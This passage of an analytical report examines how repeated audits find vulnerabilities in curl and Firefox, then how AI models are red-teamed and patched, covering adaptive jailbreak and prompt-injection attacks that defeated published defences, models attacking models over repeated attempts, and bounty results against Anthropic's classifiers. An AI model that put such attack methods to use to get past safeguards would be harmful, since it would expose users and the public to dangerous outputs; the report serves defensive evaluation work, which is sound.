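The curl project then signed up for Anthropic's scanner, and on 5 November it received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. In early December the scanner sent another 25 findings, all of which it rated low, and the maintainers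 put off assessing them until after the next release.

Predictions of curl's vulnerability total for the year kept proving too low. The April guess was close to 50. The developers estimated 55 in late May and more than 70 in June. By September, curl had published 45 vulnerabilities, with at least 20 more on the way, and Stenberg wondered whether the total would stay below 80. If all 19 vulnerabilities pending in December are published as planned, the total will be 88.

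### Why the finds kept coming

New code explains little of this. curl's *CVEs*, the project's list of advisories, gives the first and last affected version of each vulnerability. All 21 entries numbered 195 to 215, which curl published in June and September, affect version 8.18.0 or earlier. So all 21 were already in the code in March, when the three tools seemed to have reported most of what they could find. Five of the nine September flaws date from 2020 or before. The high-severity flaw affects versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, according to Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026), so it was also in the code in March.

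The same list roughly shows how much a single scan can miss. The 21 flaws and the high-severity one were all in version 8.20.0, which came out a week before Stenberg received the Mythos report, so they were almost certainly in the code that Mythos scanned. curl accepted only one of Mythos's findings as a vulnerability, so Mythos missed at least 21 of the 22, although some of the ordinary bugs in its report may have been the same flaws, not yet recognized as vulnerabilities. The report listed HTTP/2 among the areas covered and included no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but five of the 22 involve using memory after freeing it, and three of those are in HTTP/2.

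The results clearly depended on which tool was used or how it was run. AISLE sells an AI security system, so its claim to have beaten the big laboratories "six to zero" needs checking. The curl list confirms that the six vulnerabilities Fort names are real, all of low severity, and older than August. The newest was introduced in version 8.14.0, in 2025. The other tools therefore found nothing even though vulnerabilities remained. The list doesn't identify who found each flaw, but Stenberg credits AISLE with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or individual has found in curl.

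The reasons AISLE did better are less clear. Fort doesn't give the computing budget or the hours people spent on the search, and Stenberg describes a team of skilled humans behind the findings. The comparison is also a single episode that the winner chose to publicise. Three weeks later, Anthropic's scanner, not AISLE, was credited with finding the most serious flaw of the year.

In March, AISLE was also one of the three tools that seemed to have reported most of what they could find. It then found six of June's vulnerabilities, which Stenberg confirms, and six of September's. AISLE claims 18 of October's in the title of a later post, which fits Stenberg's total of 35. A tool that seems to have run out of vulnerabilities to report may therefore find more later, whether the change after March was in the model, the instructions or the amount of effort.

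AISLE's work also drives much of the trend. Excluding its finds lowers the totals for the June, September and October releases from 18, 9 and 24 to 12, 3 and 6. The lower totals aren't exactly what would have happened without AISLE, because other people might have found some of the same flaws. But a reader would draw opposite conclusions about whether curl's flaws were running out depending on whether this one company's finds were counted.

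More people were also looking for flaws. AISLE (2026) says that Stenberg's post about Mythos set off a wave of research and a flood of reports. The post may have added to the flood, but reports had already doubled by April, so it can't have started it. Stenberg describes a more lasting cause in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). He writes that whenever curl publishes vulnerabilities with their fixes, many researchers give them to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the patches. For example, three problems fixed in the June release all involved a dot at the end of a host name. Growth curves are usually based on the assumption that finding one flaw doesn't affect the chance of finding another. Here each find made related flaws easier to discover, so one burst of reports could partly be a result of the previous one.

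These searchers also looked for flaws that curl's fuzzers were poorly suited to find. By mid-November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented only 14 of them. Many of the others caused curl to reuse the wrong connection, leak a password or skip a security check, without crashing.

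Changes in the severity rules had the opposite effect. During the autumn, the maintainers began raising the threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. Many AI-written reports described strange sequences of options that nobody was likely to use, and the maintainers increasingly classed these as ordinary bugs. That makes the November figures look better than they would have under the June rules. The difference could be large, because 36 of the 45 scanner findings fell just below the threshold. If a third of those 36 had counted as vulnerabilities, the total would have been 17 instead of five.

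The rule change can't explain why the totals rose earlier in the year, but it makes any fall after October harder to interpret. Moving low- and medium-severity reports to a public tracker has also made incoming reports harder to count. The number of high-severity flaws depends less on where the threshold is set, but three in almost six years are far too few to show a trend.

The curl record gives no good reason to think that the project's flaws had nearly run out by December, but it doesn't show that patching was pointless either. The developers fixed dozens of old vulnerabilities that an attacker could have found with the same tools. And as project B shows, finds can rise while the number of remaining flaws falls.

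### Firefox and the claim that flaws are finite

The number of fixes jumped even more sharply in Firefox. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, early in 2026. The next Anthropic model to examine the browser, an early version of Mythos, led to 271 in Firefox 150. Few of those 271 flaws can have been introduced in so short a time. If Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had kept running Opus 4.6 until a round found nothing, many of them could still have remained.

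The removal method from the previous section, which estimates a total from two successive searches, fails here. With 22 finds and then 271, it gives 22²/(22 − 271), or about minus two flaws. The negative result is a sign that the second search was not a repeat of the first. The model had changed, and the amount of code and effort may have changed too, so 271 divided by 22 doesn't measure how much better Mythos is.

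Firefox has tens of millions of lines of code, while curl has 176,000, and three other AI tools had searched curl before Mythos did. The 271 fixes in Firefox and the single vulnerability in curl therefore don't mean that Firefox's developers are careless.

Mozilla argued that defects are finite and that developers are entering a period in which they can find them all. The first claim is hard to dispute for one fixed version of a program, because a finite program can contain only a finite number of mistakes. Each good patch removes at least one of them.

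Developers keep changing the code, however. Stenberg points out that every bug fix or new feature may introduce another problem. The number of flaws will approach zero only if developers remove them faster than they add them. AI review of new code should help, and curl already uses it, but two of the 21 vulnerabilities on curl's list first appeared as recently as January.

It also matters what counts as a "defect". Stenberg complains that people can combine libcurl's options, protocols and functions in an almost infinite number of ways, and that AI systems will keep trying them all. If every surprising result counts as a vulnerability, the supply is practically endless. Mozilla's claim is much more plausible for serious flaws, because there are fewer of them and people are more likely to agree on what they are.

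The second half of the claim, that developers can find them all, depends on whether some tool has a reasonable chance of finding each one. Curl's experience in August counts against assuming this too early, because two leading systems had nothing more to report and other searchers then found dozens of vulnerabilities within a few weeks. But it also fits Mozilla's longer-term view, because other AI tools found most of what those two had missed. Nobody can tell from the record how many more such surprises there will be.

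A writer on the forum LessWrong guessed more specifically that Mythos had found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, 25 to 43 severe flaws remain for every 100 it found. Later searches can show that this guess is too high but can't easily confirm it. If people later find 60 more severe flaws in the same code for every 100 Mythos found, the guess was wrong. If they find only ten, the guess may have been right or too low, or the later searches may have missed the same flaws Mythos did.

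The number of security fixes in each new Firefox release therefore isn't a fair test by itself. It could be low because the same model was run again on code it had already searched, or high because of new features. A fair test would require finding out when each severe flaw fixed after Firefox 150 entered the code, and counting only those in code that Mythos had reviewed.

The curl list allows a small version of this test. Of the 22 flaws that were almost certainly in the code Mythos scanned in May, three are medium severity and one is high. Mythos's only confirmed finding was low severity, so it found none of those four. If it had a 70% chance of finding each one independently, it would have missed all four less than 1% of the time. The test is somewhat unfair because earlier tools had already removed many of the easier flaws from curl and this was a single scan. But a share measured on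 Firefox clearly doesn't carry over to a program that other tools have already searched.

### Keeping a record that can show flaws running out

A team running its own rounds can avoid most of these problems by recording more than the date of each find. For every search, it should note the hours or computing cost, the tool and its version, the instructions, and the code covered. For every flaw, it should note the severity, the rule used to decide it, and the first affected version. The team can then compare finds per unit of effort and follow one body of old code, as Ozment and Schechter did. If it changes the severity rule, it should reassess a sample of old reports under the new one to learn how much of any fall the change caused.

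The team can also run its current tool on an old release. Suppose the tool finds 30 flaws in last year's version and two in today's, with the same budget, and the team has patched 28 of the 30 in between. The tool can find such flaws, so the low count in today's version is good evidence that patching has removed most of the flaws it can find. If it finds two in each version, the low count reflects the tool's limits more than the software's security. If the tool is an AI model, the team should use unpublished flaws so that the model can't recognise them.

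This comparison covers only flaws the tool can find, so running it with Mythos or Codex Security in August would not have revealed the flaws AISLE was about to report.

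## Repeated red-teaming and patching of AI models

A patch to an AI model usually makes an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out, unlike most fixes to a program such as curl. This applies both to further training and to adding a classifier, a second model that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs. A round that finds nothing may therefore mean only that an attack that works one time in five happened to fail.

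### Patches that work some of the time

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how often a successful attack works again. They built 21 scenarios in which one AI model does a task, such as reviewing code or taking notes on a meeting, while another tries to make it break a rule. They saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks and replayed each attack's inputs three times against the same model, without patching it. The attack worked again in 125 of 186 trials, or 67%.

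A team that patches a model, replays the attack once and sees it fail has learned very little, because a third of these replays failed even without a patch. If every attack had a 67% chance of working again, three replays in a row would still fail about 4% of the time without a patch, and five in a row about 0.4% of the time. Some attacks work far less often than that, so the team should replay each one several times both before and after patching.

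Jain and colleagues also tested a patch, a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradicted the main document. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 out of 270 (41%) to 70 out of 270 (26%). In two scenarios where the attacker claimed false authority, they fell from 23 out of 90 to none. In one about protecting a previous user's password, they stayed at 18 out of 45. The overall drop doesn't show that the patch almost eliminated one kind of flaw and did not reduce another.

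The total also depends on the scoring rule. In an experiment with three leading models, the main rule gave 108 successes in 945 contests. Excluding cases in which the model may have approved code that the attacker had already repaired lowered the count to 97. Counting every appearance of protected text, even inside a refusal, raised it to 152. The success rate on the same transcripts could therefore be from 10% to 16%.

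Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this difficulty is general. Earlier research mostly attacked image classifiers, where an attack succeeded if it produced a wrong label and the attacker could change each pixel only slightly. For language models, "harmful" has no such clear definition, and any text could be an attack. Researchers often use another model to judge the answers, but a defence that filters answers with a similar judge will score almost perfectly, even if some attacks fool both. Companies also update hosted models without announcing it, so two rounds a month apart may not test the same model.

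Another risk is that retraining a model to resist one style of attack can weaken its resistance to an older one, because all of its behaviour depends on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After each retraining, a team should therefore replay every old attack several times and compare success rates, since a partly reopened flaw could easily go unnoticed if each attack is tried only once.

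### Twelve defences that had looked strong

A low attack success rate means little if the attacker never adjusts to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025, accepted at USENIX Security 2026) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injections and others against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. The paper's attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

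The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks, or weak automated searches that nobody had designed with the defence in mind. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which try something, observe the result and use it to choose the next attempt. They had four general methods:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help.
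- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures.
- Search generates many variants and builds on the best ones.
- Human red-teamers devise attacks by hand.

The table gives results for some of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
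| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign had reported that attacks from a fixed set succeeded only 2% of the time in the same kind of setting. Data Sentinel, which checks whether an input stops the model from repeating a secret key, had reported missing almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case and got the model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

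These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. Against the filters, for example, the automated search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a product would normally hide. The 90% figures therefore don't predict how often attacks on a deployed product will succeed. But they do show that the original figures, which were nearly clean for most of the 12 defences, had more to do with the old attacks, which couldn't adapt, than with the defences.

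People also found attacks that the automated methods missed. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human red-teamers together succeeded 100% of the time. This compares one search method with many people's combined efforts, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better. But it suggests that a team using only automated attacks should be wary of rounds in which it finds none that succeed.

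### Fifteen attempts instead of one

Jain and colleagues measured how much difference a few more attempts make. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, five times in every scenario. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see its earlier inputs, the replies and the scores. The defender started a fresh session each time, with no memory of earlier ones.

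| Defender | Attacker succeeded on first attempt | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In the version listed for ICML 2026, Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 attempts, slightly lower than their earlier figures. Success was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, when they stopped the experiment to save computing costs.

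Repetition alone could explain most of the rise, so it doesn't prove that the attackers were learning. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, which is close to the result for Gemini. For the other two defenders, no successes in 315 first attempts is compatible, by the rule of three, with a success rate of almost 1% per attempt, and so with about a 13% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

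A separate experiment gives much better evidence that attackers learn from earlier attempts. In three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history also had 15 attempts but won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved repaired code, but 11 wins to none is still a large difference. A team therefore can't use an audit that sends each attack once to estimate how a persistent attacker would do, even by multiplying the result by the number of attempts.

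In another experiment, giving the defender a memory also cut successful attacks, from 31 out of 54 to 17. But an attacker who can open a new session will avoid that protection.

Jain and colleagues also report that the three attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone, but together they had three times as many contests. The researchers counted two inputs as the same only if the text was identical. Evidently no two were, because the combined totals equal the sums of the three attackers' wins. Counting the scenarios in which each attacker succeeded would better test whether they found different weaknesses.

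| Defender | Successful inputs, best attacker | Successful inputs, all three | Scenarios, best attacker | Scenarios, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 | 9 | 12 |

By this count, two more attackers added no new scenarios against Opus, one against GPT-5.4 and three against Gemini. Opus was the most successful attacker overall, but it won none of its 15 contests in a scenario about a game merchant, where the other two attackers succeeded. In a later experiment, Opus won 10 of 45 contests in the same scenario, so the earlier result may not reflect a blind spot. It may have been bad luck, which would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, or one of the hosted models may have changed in between.

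### Training on the attacks that worked

The obvious way to patch a model is to train it on the attacks that succeeded. Nasr and colleagues found that defences trained on fixed sets of attacks failed against new ones, and they point out that researchers had already learned this from image classifiers. Searching for new attacks on the current model throughout training helped image classifiers, but they resisted only the kind of attack used in the search.

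OpenAI's work with GPT-Red follows that approach. Nasr and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't make resistance to today's automated attacks their goal, and this applies to any such loop. They argue that these attacks are less reliable against language models than against image classifiers, so resisting them is necessary for security but not sufficient.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have had a larger test on unfamiliar attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of each kind, and other programs translate, paraphrase and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated red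 team adds more attacks, and the developers train the classifiers on all of this.

To test an improved version, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attack attempts that used techniques missing from the training examples. The model alone refused 14% of these attempts, while the model with classifiers refused over 95%, so the classifiers had learned to block more than the attacks they were trained on.

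This is still a single test of a trained system, without repeated rounds of attack and retraining. The unfamiliar attacks also came from the developers' own collection. Sharma and colleagues used their jailbreak dataset to choose how sensitive the two classifiers should be, although two settings can't capture much detail about thousands of attacks. People who hadn't helped build the classifiers soon provided a harder test.

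### One defence against successive adversaries

The main aim of the classifiers was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. The questions were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Stage | Adversaries and effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 405 invited, about 183 active; about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
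| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people; about 3,700 hours | Nobody passed every level for five days, then four people did, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Updated input and output classifiers | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk flaws, including four universal jailbreaks |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | Two high-risk flaws, including one universal jailbreak |
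| Two-stage version | 569,000 queries | Five high-risk flaws; no universal jailbreak within the bounty programme |
| Production version | 198,000 queries; about 1,736 hours | One high-risk flaw; no universal jailbreak |

Anthropic offered the invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to produce answers to ten questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards. None of the testers' 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. But the prototype they tested also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which few customers would have tolerated.

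One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, and they didn't count the jailbreak against the classifier. That is fair for judging the classifier, but the error was still a flaw in the whole system, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release it.

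The public challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. A five-day test would have missed all four successes.

Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week, so patches didn't contribute to the late successes. The company notes that its automatic grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get. The invited testers had also received some feedback, but the system, the questions and the people all differed between the two stages, so nobody can say how much of the difference in outcome came from having new adversaries.

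In May 2025, Anthropic began another invitation-only programme to test an updated version guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000. The participants then moved on to Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the four later versions in the table. The oldest of these guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its figures probably include results from that programme.

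Further testing of that version showed that judging questions and answers separately left gaps, so the next version read them together. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found about 19 such flaws per million queries in the oldest version, nine in each of the next two and five in the production version.

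The improvement is less certain than it looks from those figures. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 queries would uncover 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage version's rate, they would find one or none about 48% of the time. So the comparison is only modest evidence that the production version is harder to break than the oldest one, and almost no evidence that it is harder to break than the version before it. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards along the way, and a patient expert's query isn't equivalent to a beginner's.

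The discovery times also show no clear trend. The universal jailbreaks in the oldest version took 27 hours on average to find, and the one in the next version took 100 hours. High-risk flaws in the two-stage version took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the production version took 30.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* emphasises that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak in the production version. Participants in the bounty programme had not found one in the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, later reported that a new automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier protecting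 OpenAI's GPT-5.

The successful outsiders had access and time as well as a fresh perspective. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. The company also found that sustained work with the same testers uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations did. A new tester may need weeks to learn a system before their failure to find flaws is much evidence of its security.

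In June 2026, the argument shifted to what counts as a flaw. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic called this "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the government's report, thought the model was working as intended, because defenders make such requests every day.

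Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Retesting one known attack provides little evidence about others. Even for that attack, if 1% of independent attempts get through, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

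Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It should help with disputes like the one Kovacs describes, in which a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. Unless both sides accept a rule in advance, one can report a broken safeguard and the other a clean round from the same evidence.

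### From an audit to millions of attempts

An audit might include thousands of attempts, while a popular model receives billions of requests. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that dangerous requests usually vary so much in their chance of getting through that the share still unanswered falls slowly, roughly as a power law. This makes extrapolation harder than it would be if every request had the same chance. After k attempts per request, the unanswered share is proportional to k^(−b), where b is a constant that the team estimates from its data.

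Suppose a team tries to get a model to comply with 200 forbidden requests. After 100 attempts at each, the model has never complied with 80 of them, and after 1,000 attempts, that number falls to 40. Ten times as many attempts halved the number, so b is about 0.3. If the pattern continues, 20 will remain after 10,000 attempts and 10 after 100,000.

Forty requests survive 1,000 attempts, far more than a team would predict if it assumed all requests were equally hard. Under that assumption, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, each attempt has a 0.9% chance of success, and almost no requests should survive 1,000. Those 40 would look safe in a small audit, but half of them succeed when an attacker makes ten times as many attempts.

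The forecast is still rough. With 200 requests, sampling error alone means the 20% left after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from about 14% to 26%. Even if the earlier figure is exact, the forecast for 100,000 attempts then ranges from about 2% to 10%, or four to 21 requests. The curve could also flatten if some requests can never succeed, or drop suddenly if the attacker learns something. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers with a memory did far better than attackers making the same number of unconnected attempts.

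*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies a related problem, in which many users ask different questions and a few of the questions set off a rare behaviour. The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour. This probability can be far too small to notice by asking once. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a team can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

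The team then applies extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, to the highest probabilities to estimate how high they would go in a much larger set of queries. In an invented example, the team tests 1,000 queries and finds the pattern in the second column. The third column assumes the same pattern continues.

| Chance of producing the behaviour | Queries out of 1,000 tested | Queries expected out of 1,000,000 |
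|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| At least 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| At least 1 in 100 | 0 | 10 |
| At least 1 in 10 | 0 | 1 |

If the team had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, it would have had less than one chance in 1,000 of seeing the behaviour, so the round would almost certainly have been clean. Yet the probabilities imply that the behaviour should appear once or twice among a million users with similar queries, and that one of those users will probably have a query that triggers it about one time in ten.

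This forecast depends on the pattern continuing. If each tenfold increase in the number of queries only doubled the highest probability, the highest in a million queries would be about one in 1,250, not one in ten. The paper suggests testing how well the extreme-value distribution fits and adding uncertainty estimates. A team can also measure its forecast error by predicting the worst result in the next 100,000 queries and then running them.

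A larger limitation for security is that the forecasts assume later queries resemble the tested ones. The paper studies only changes in the number of queries, and its discussion acknowledges that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. As an alternative, it mentions searching directly for queries that produce the behaviour, which is what a red team does. Such forecasts are therefore more useful for estimating accidents among ordinary users than for estimating what a determined attacker will find.

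### What layers of protection can add

Defenders can argue that several safeguards together make attacks too slow, costly or unreliable for most people, even if attackers will eventually get past any single one. Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of combining safeguards on a random sample of their testers' prompts. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, because testers had often disguised their questions so heavily that the answers were useless. Safety training lowered this rate to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

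A layer adds more protection when it misses different attacks from the other layers. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss exactly the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that two ordinary classifiers tended to make similar mistakes, while the mistakes of a probe, a small detector that reads the protected model's internal activity, were more independent. Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers and used much less compute.

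Attacks that get past the safeguards can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise the request and the reply. On a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. The researchers caution that the size of the drop varied a lot, so attackers may well find methods that reduce accuracy less.

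Monitoring across conversations makes repeated attempts harder to sustain. Testers needed 198,000 queries to find one high-risk flaw in the production classifiers. If nearly every query were blocked and the company suspended each account after 100 blocked queries, an attacker making that many queries would need about 2,000 accounts. This is probably why UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic as well as checking each interaction. Red-team results from accounts that are never suspended can overstate how easily an ordinary customer could repeat the attack.

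Anthropic lists several other layers, including manual vetting of users who get access without the classifiers, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, monitoring of forums and black markets, and rapid-response options. In a newer layer, the model assesses each conversation after it replies. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that on Fable 5 these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

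The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that both missed. Zhang and colleagues have more persuasive evidence that the new layer is different, because since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. This also means that those methods produced no alerts about the misuse while it was going on.

Layered defenses add much more difficulty to discovering a jailbreak than to copying one. The first person may need 30 hours or a team of experts, but if they publish the jailbreak, everyone else can use it in minutes. If the developer takes a week to block it, anyone can use it during that week. Teams should therefore rehearse the response as well as the attack, by giving the people on duty a working jailbreak without warning and timing how long they take to detect and block it.

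## Deciding when to stop, when to bring in a fresh adversary, and what to report

Suppose ten hard flaws remain in a program, and the current team has a 1% chance of finding each one in another round. That round costs $20,000 and should find 0.1 flaws on average, so each flaw found costs about $200,000. A fresh team charges $60,000 but has a 30% chance of finding each flaw, so it should find three on average, at about $20,000 each, a tenth of the current team's cost per flaw.

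### The cost of the next find

The expected cost per find is the price of a round divided by the number of flaws the round should find. That number is the sum of the detection probabilities of the remaining flaws, so which adversary costs less per find can change as flaws are patched. The table uses the earlier program, which has 20 easy flaws and ten hard ones. The current team finds each easy flaw with probability 0.5 and each hard one with probability 0.01, and the fresh team finds each flaw of either kind with probability 0.3.

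| Rounds completed by the current team | Cost per find, current team | Cost per find, fresh team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $6,700 |
| 1 | $3,900 | $10,100 |
| 2 | $7,700 | $13,500 |
| 3 | $14,800 | $16,400 |
| 4 | $27,700 | $18,400 |
| 5 | $49,100 | $19,700 |

The current team is better value for the first four rounds. It would become better value again if developers added a lot of new code with easy-to-find flaws.

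Nobody knows in advance whether a fresh team will have a 30% chance of finding each hard flaw. It may search just as the current team does, in which case the chance is 1%. If the two cases are equally likely and only the ten hard flaws remain, the expected number of finds is 1.55, at $38,700 each. The fresh team costs less per find than the current team unless the chance that it searches differently is below about 7%.

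A short trial can narrow the uncertainty. The organisation reintroduces 20 old flaws that the current team missed into a test copy. If the newcomers find six, their chance of finding such a flaw is probably between 12% and 54%, which puts the cost per find between $11,000 and $50,000. Even $50,000 is far below $200,000, so the trial is precise enough for this decision, provided the remaining flaws are no harder to find than the old ones.

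Microsoft's post on fuzzing curves gives a rule for deciding when finding another vulnerability would cost too much. A team estimates the cost of dealing with a vulnerability after release, multiplies it by the chance that somebody finds or exploits it, and subtracts the cost of handling the bug internally. If a vulnerability would cost $500,000, the chance is 20% and handling costs $5,000, it is worth spending up to $95,000 to find the next one. The $500,000 should include losses to users, or the company will stop too early.

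By this rule the team should hire the newcomers, but each further find becomes more expensive as they find more flaws. Their first five rounds cost $20,000, $29,000, $41,000, $58,000 and $83,000 per expected find, and a sixth would cost $119,000. The team would stop after five, with 1.7 flaws left on average and an 84% chance that at least one remains. Microsoft's post points out that state-funded attackers with political or military aims will keep searching after a business stops.

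### Average costs, marginal costs and severity

Actual costs vary greatly between adversaries. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models search 12 Windows components without the source code. Each model could write up to three million tokens per component and had to support every report with a program that crashed Windows. Kim and colleagues valued each flaw at the maximum that Microsoft's bounty programme generally pays for that type of flaw.

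| Model | Flaws found | Found in the last third of the budget | Cost per flaw | Bounty value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 43 | $37 | $69 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 14 | $175 | $16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 1 | $165 | $14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 2 | $11 | $327 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 8 | $165 | $12 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 5 | $386 | $8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | $23 | $120 |

The average cost per flaw doesn't reliably predict the cost of finding the next one. Grok and Kimi both averaged $165 per flaw, but in the last third of the budget Grok found one flaw and Kimi found eight. If each model's spending was spread evenly, Grok's last flaw cost about $1,400 and Kimi's last eight cost about $100 each. DeepSeek had the lowest average cost, but it had nearly stopped finding flaws.

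Weighting flaws by severity can also change the ranking. Grok found more flaws than DeepSeek, 25 to 19, but DeepSeek's were worth more in bounties, $68,000 to $57,500, because more of them could let an attacker take control of the machine. The most expensive type of flaw earns 16 times the bounty of the cheapest. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* uses a flatter scale, with 5 points for a critical flaw and 2 for a low one. Giving Kim and colleagues' four types 5, 4, 3 and 2 points in order of price would put Grok ahead, 74 to 64. A team should choose its weights before it sees the results, based on what each type of flaw could do to its own users.

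Flaws need to be counted by a fixed rule, one per root cause, so that an adversary doesn't appear to cost less per flaw merely because it writes more reports. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) had three models analyse the same software, and they reported 15, 13 and 13 issues. The model with 15 seems to have come first partly because it split similar problems into separate findings.

### Why separate auditors miss the same flaws

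Two auditors' misses can be correlated even if the auditors have never met. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved the equivalent result for systems in which several teams separately write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote. Engineers had often assumed that the versions would fail independently, as hardware parts roughly do.

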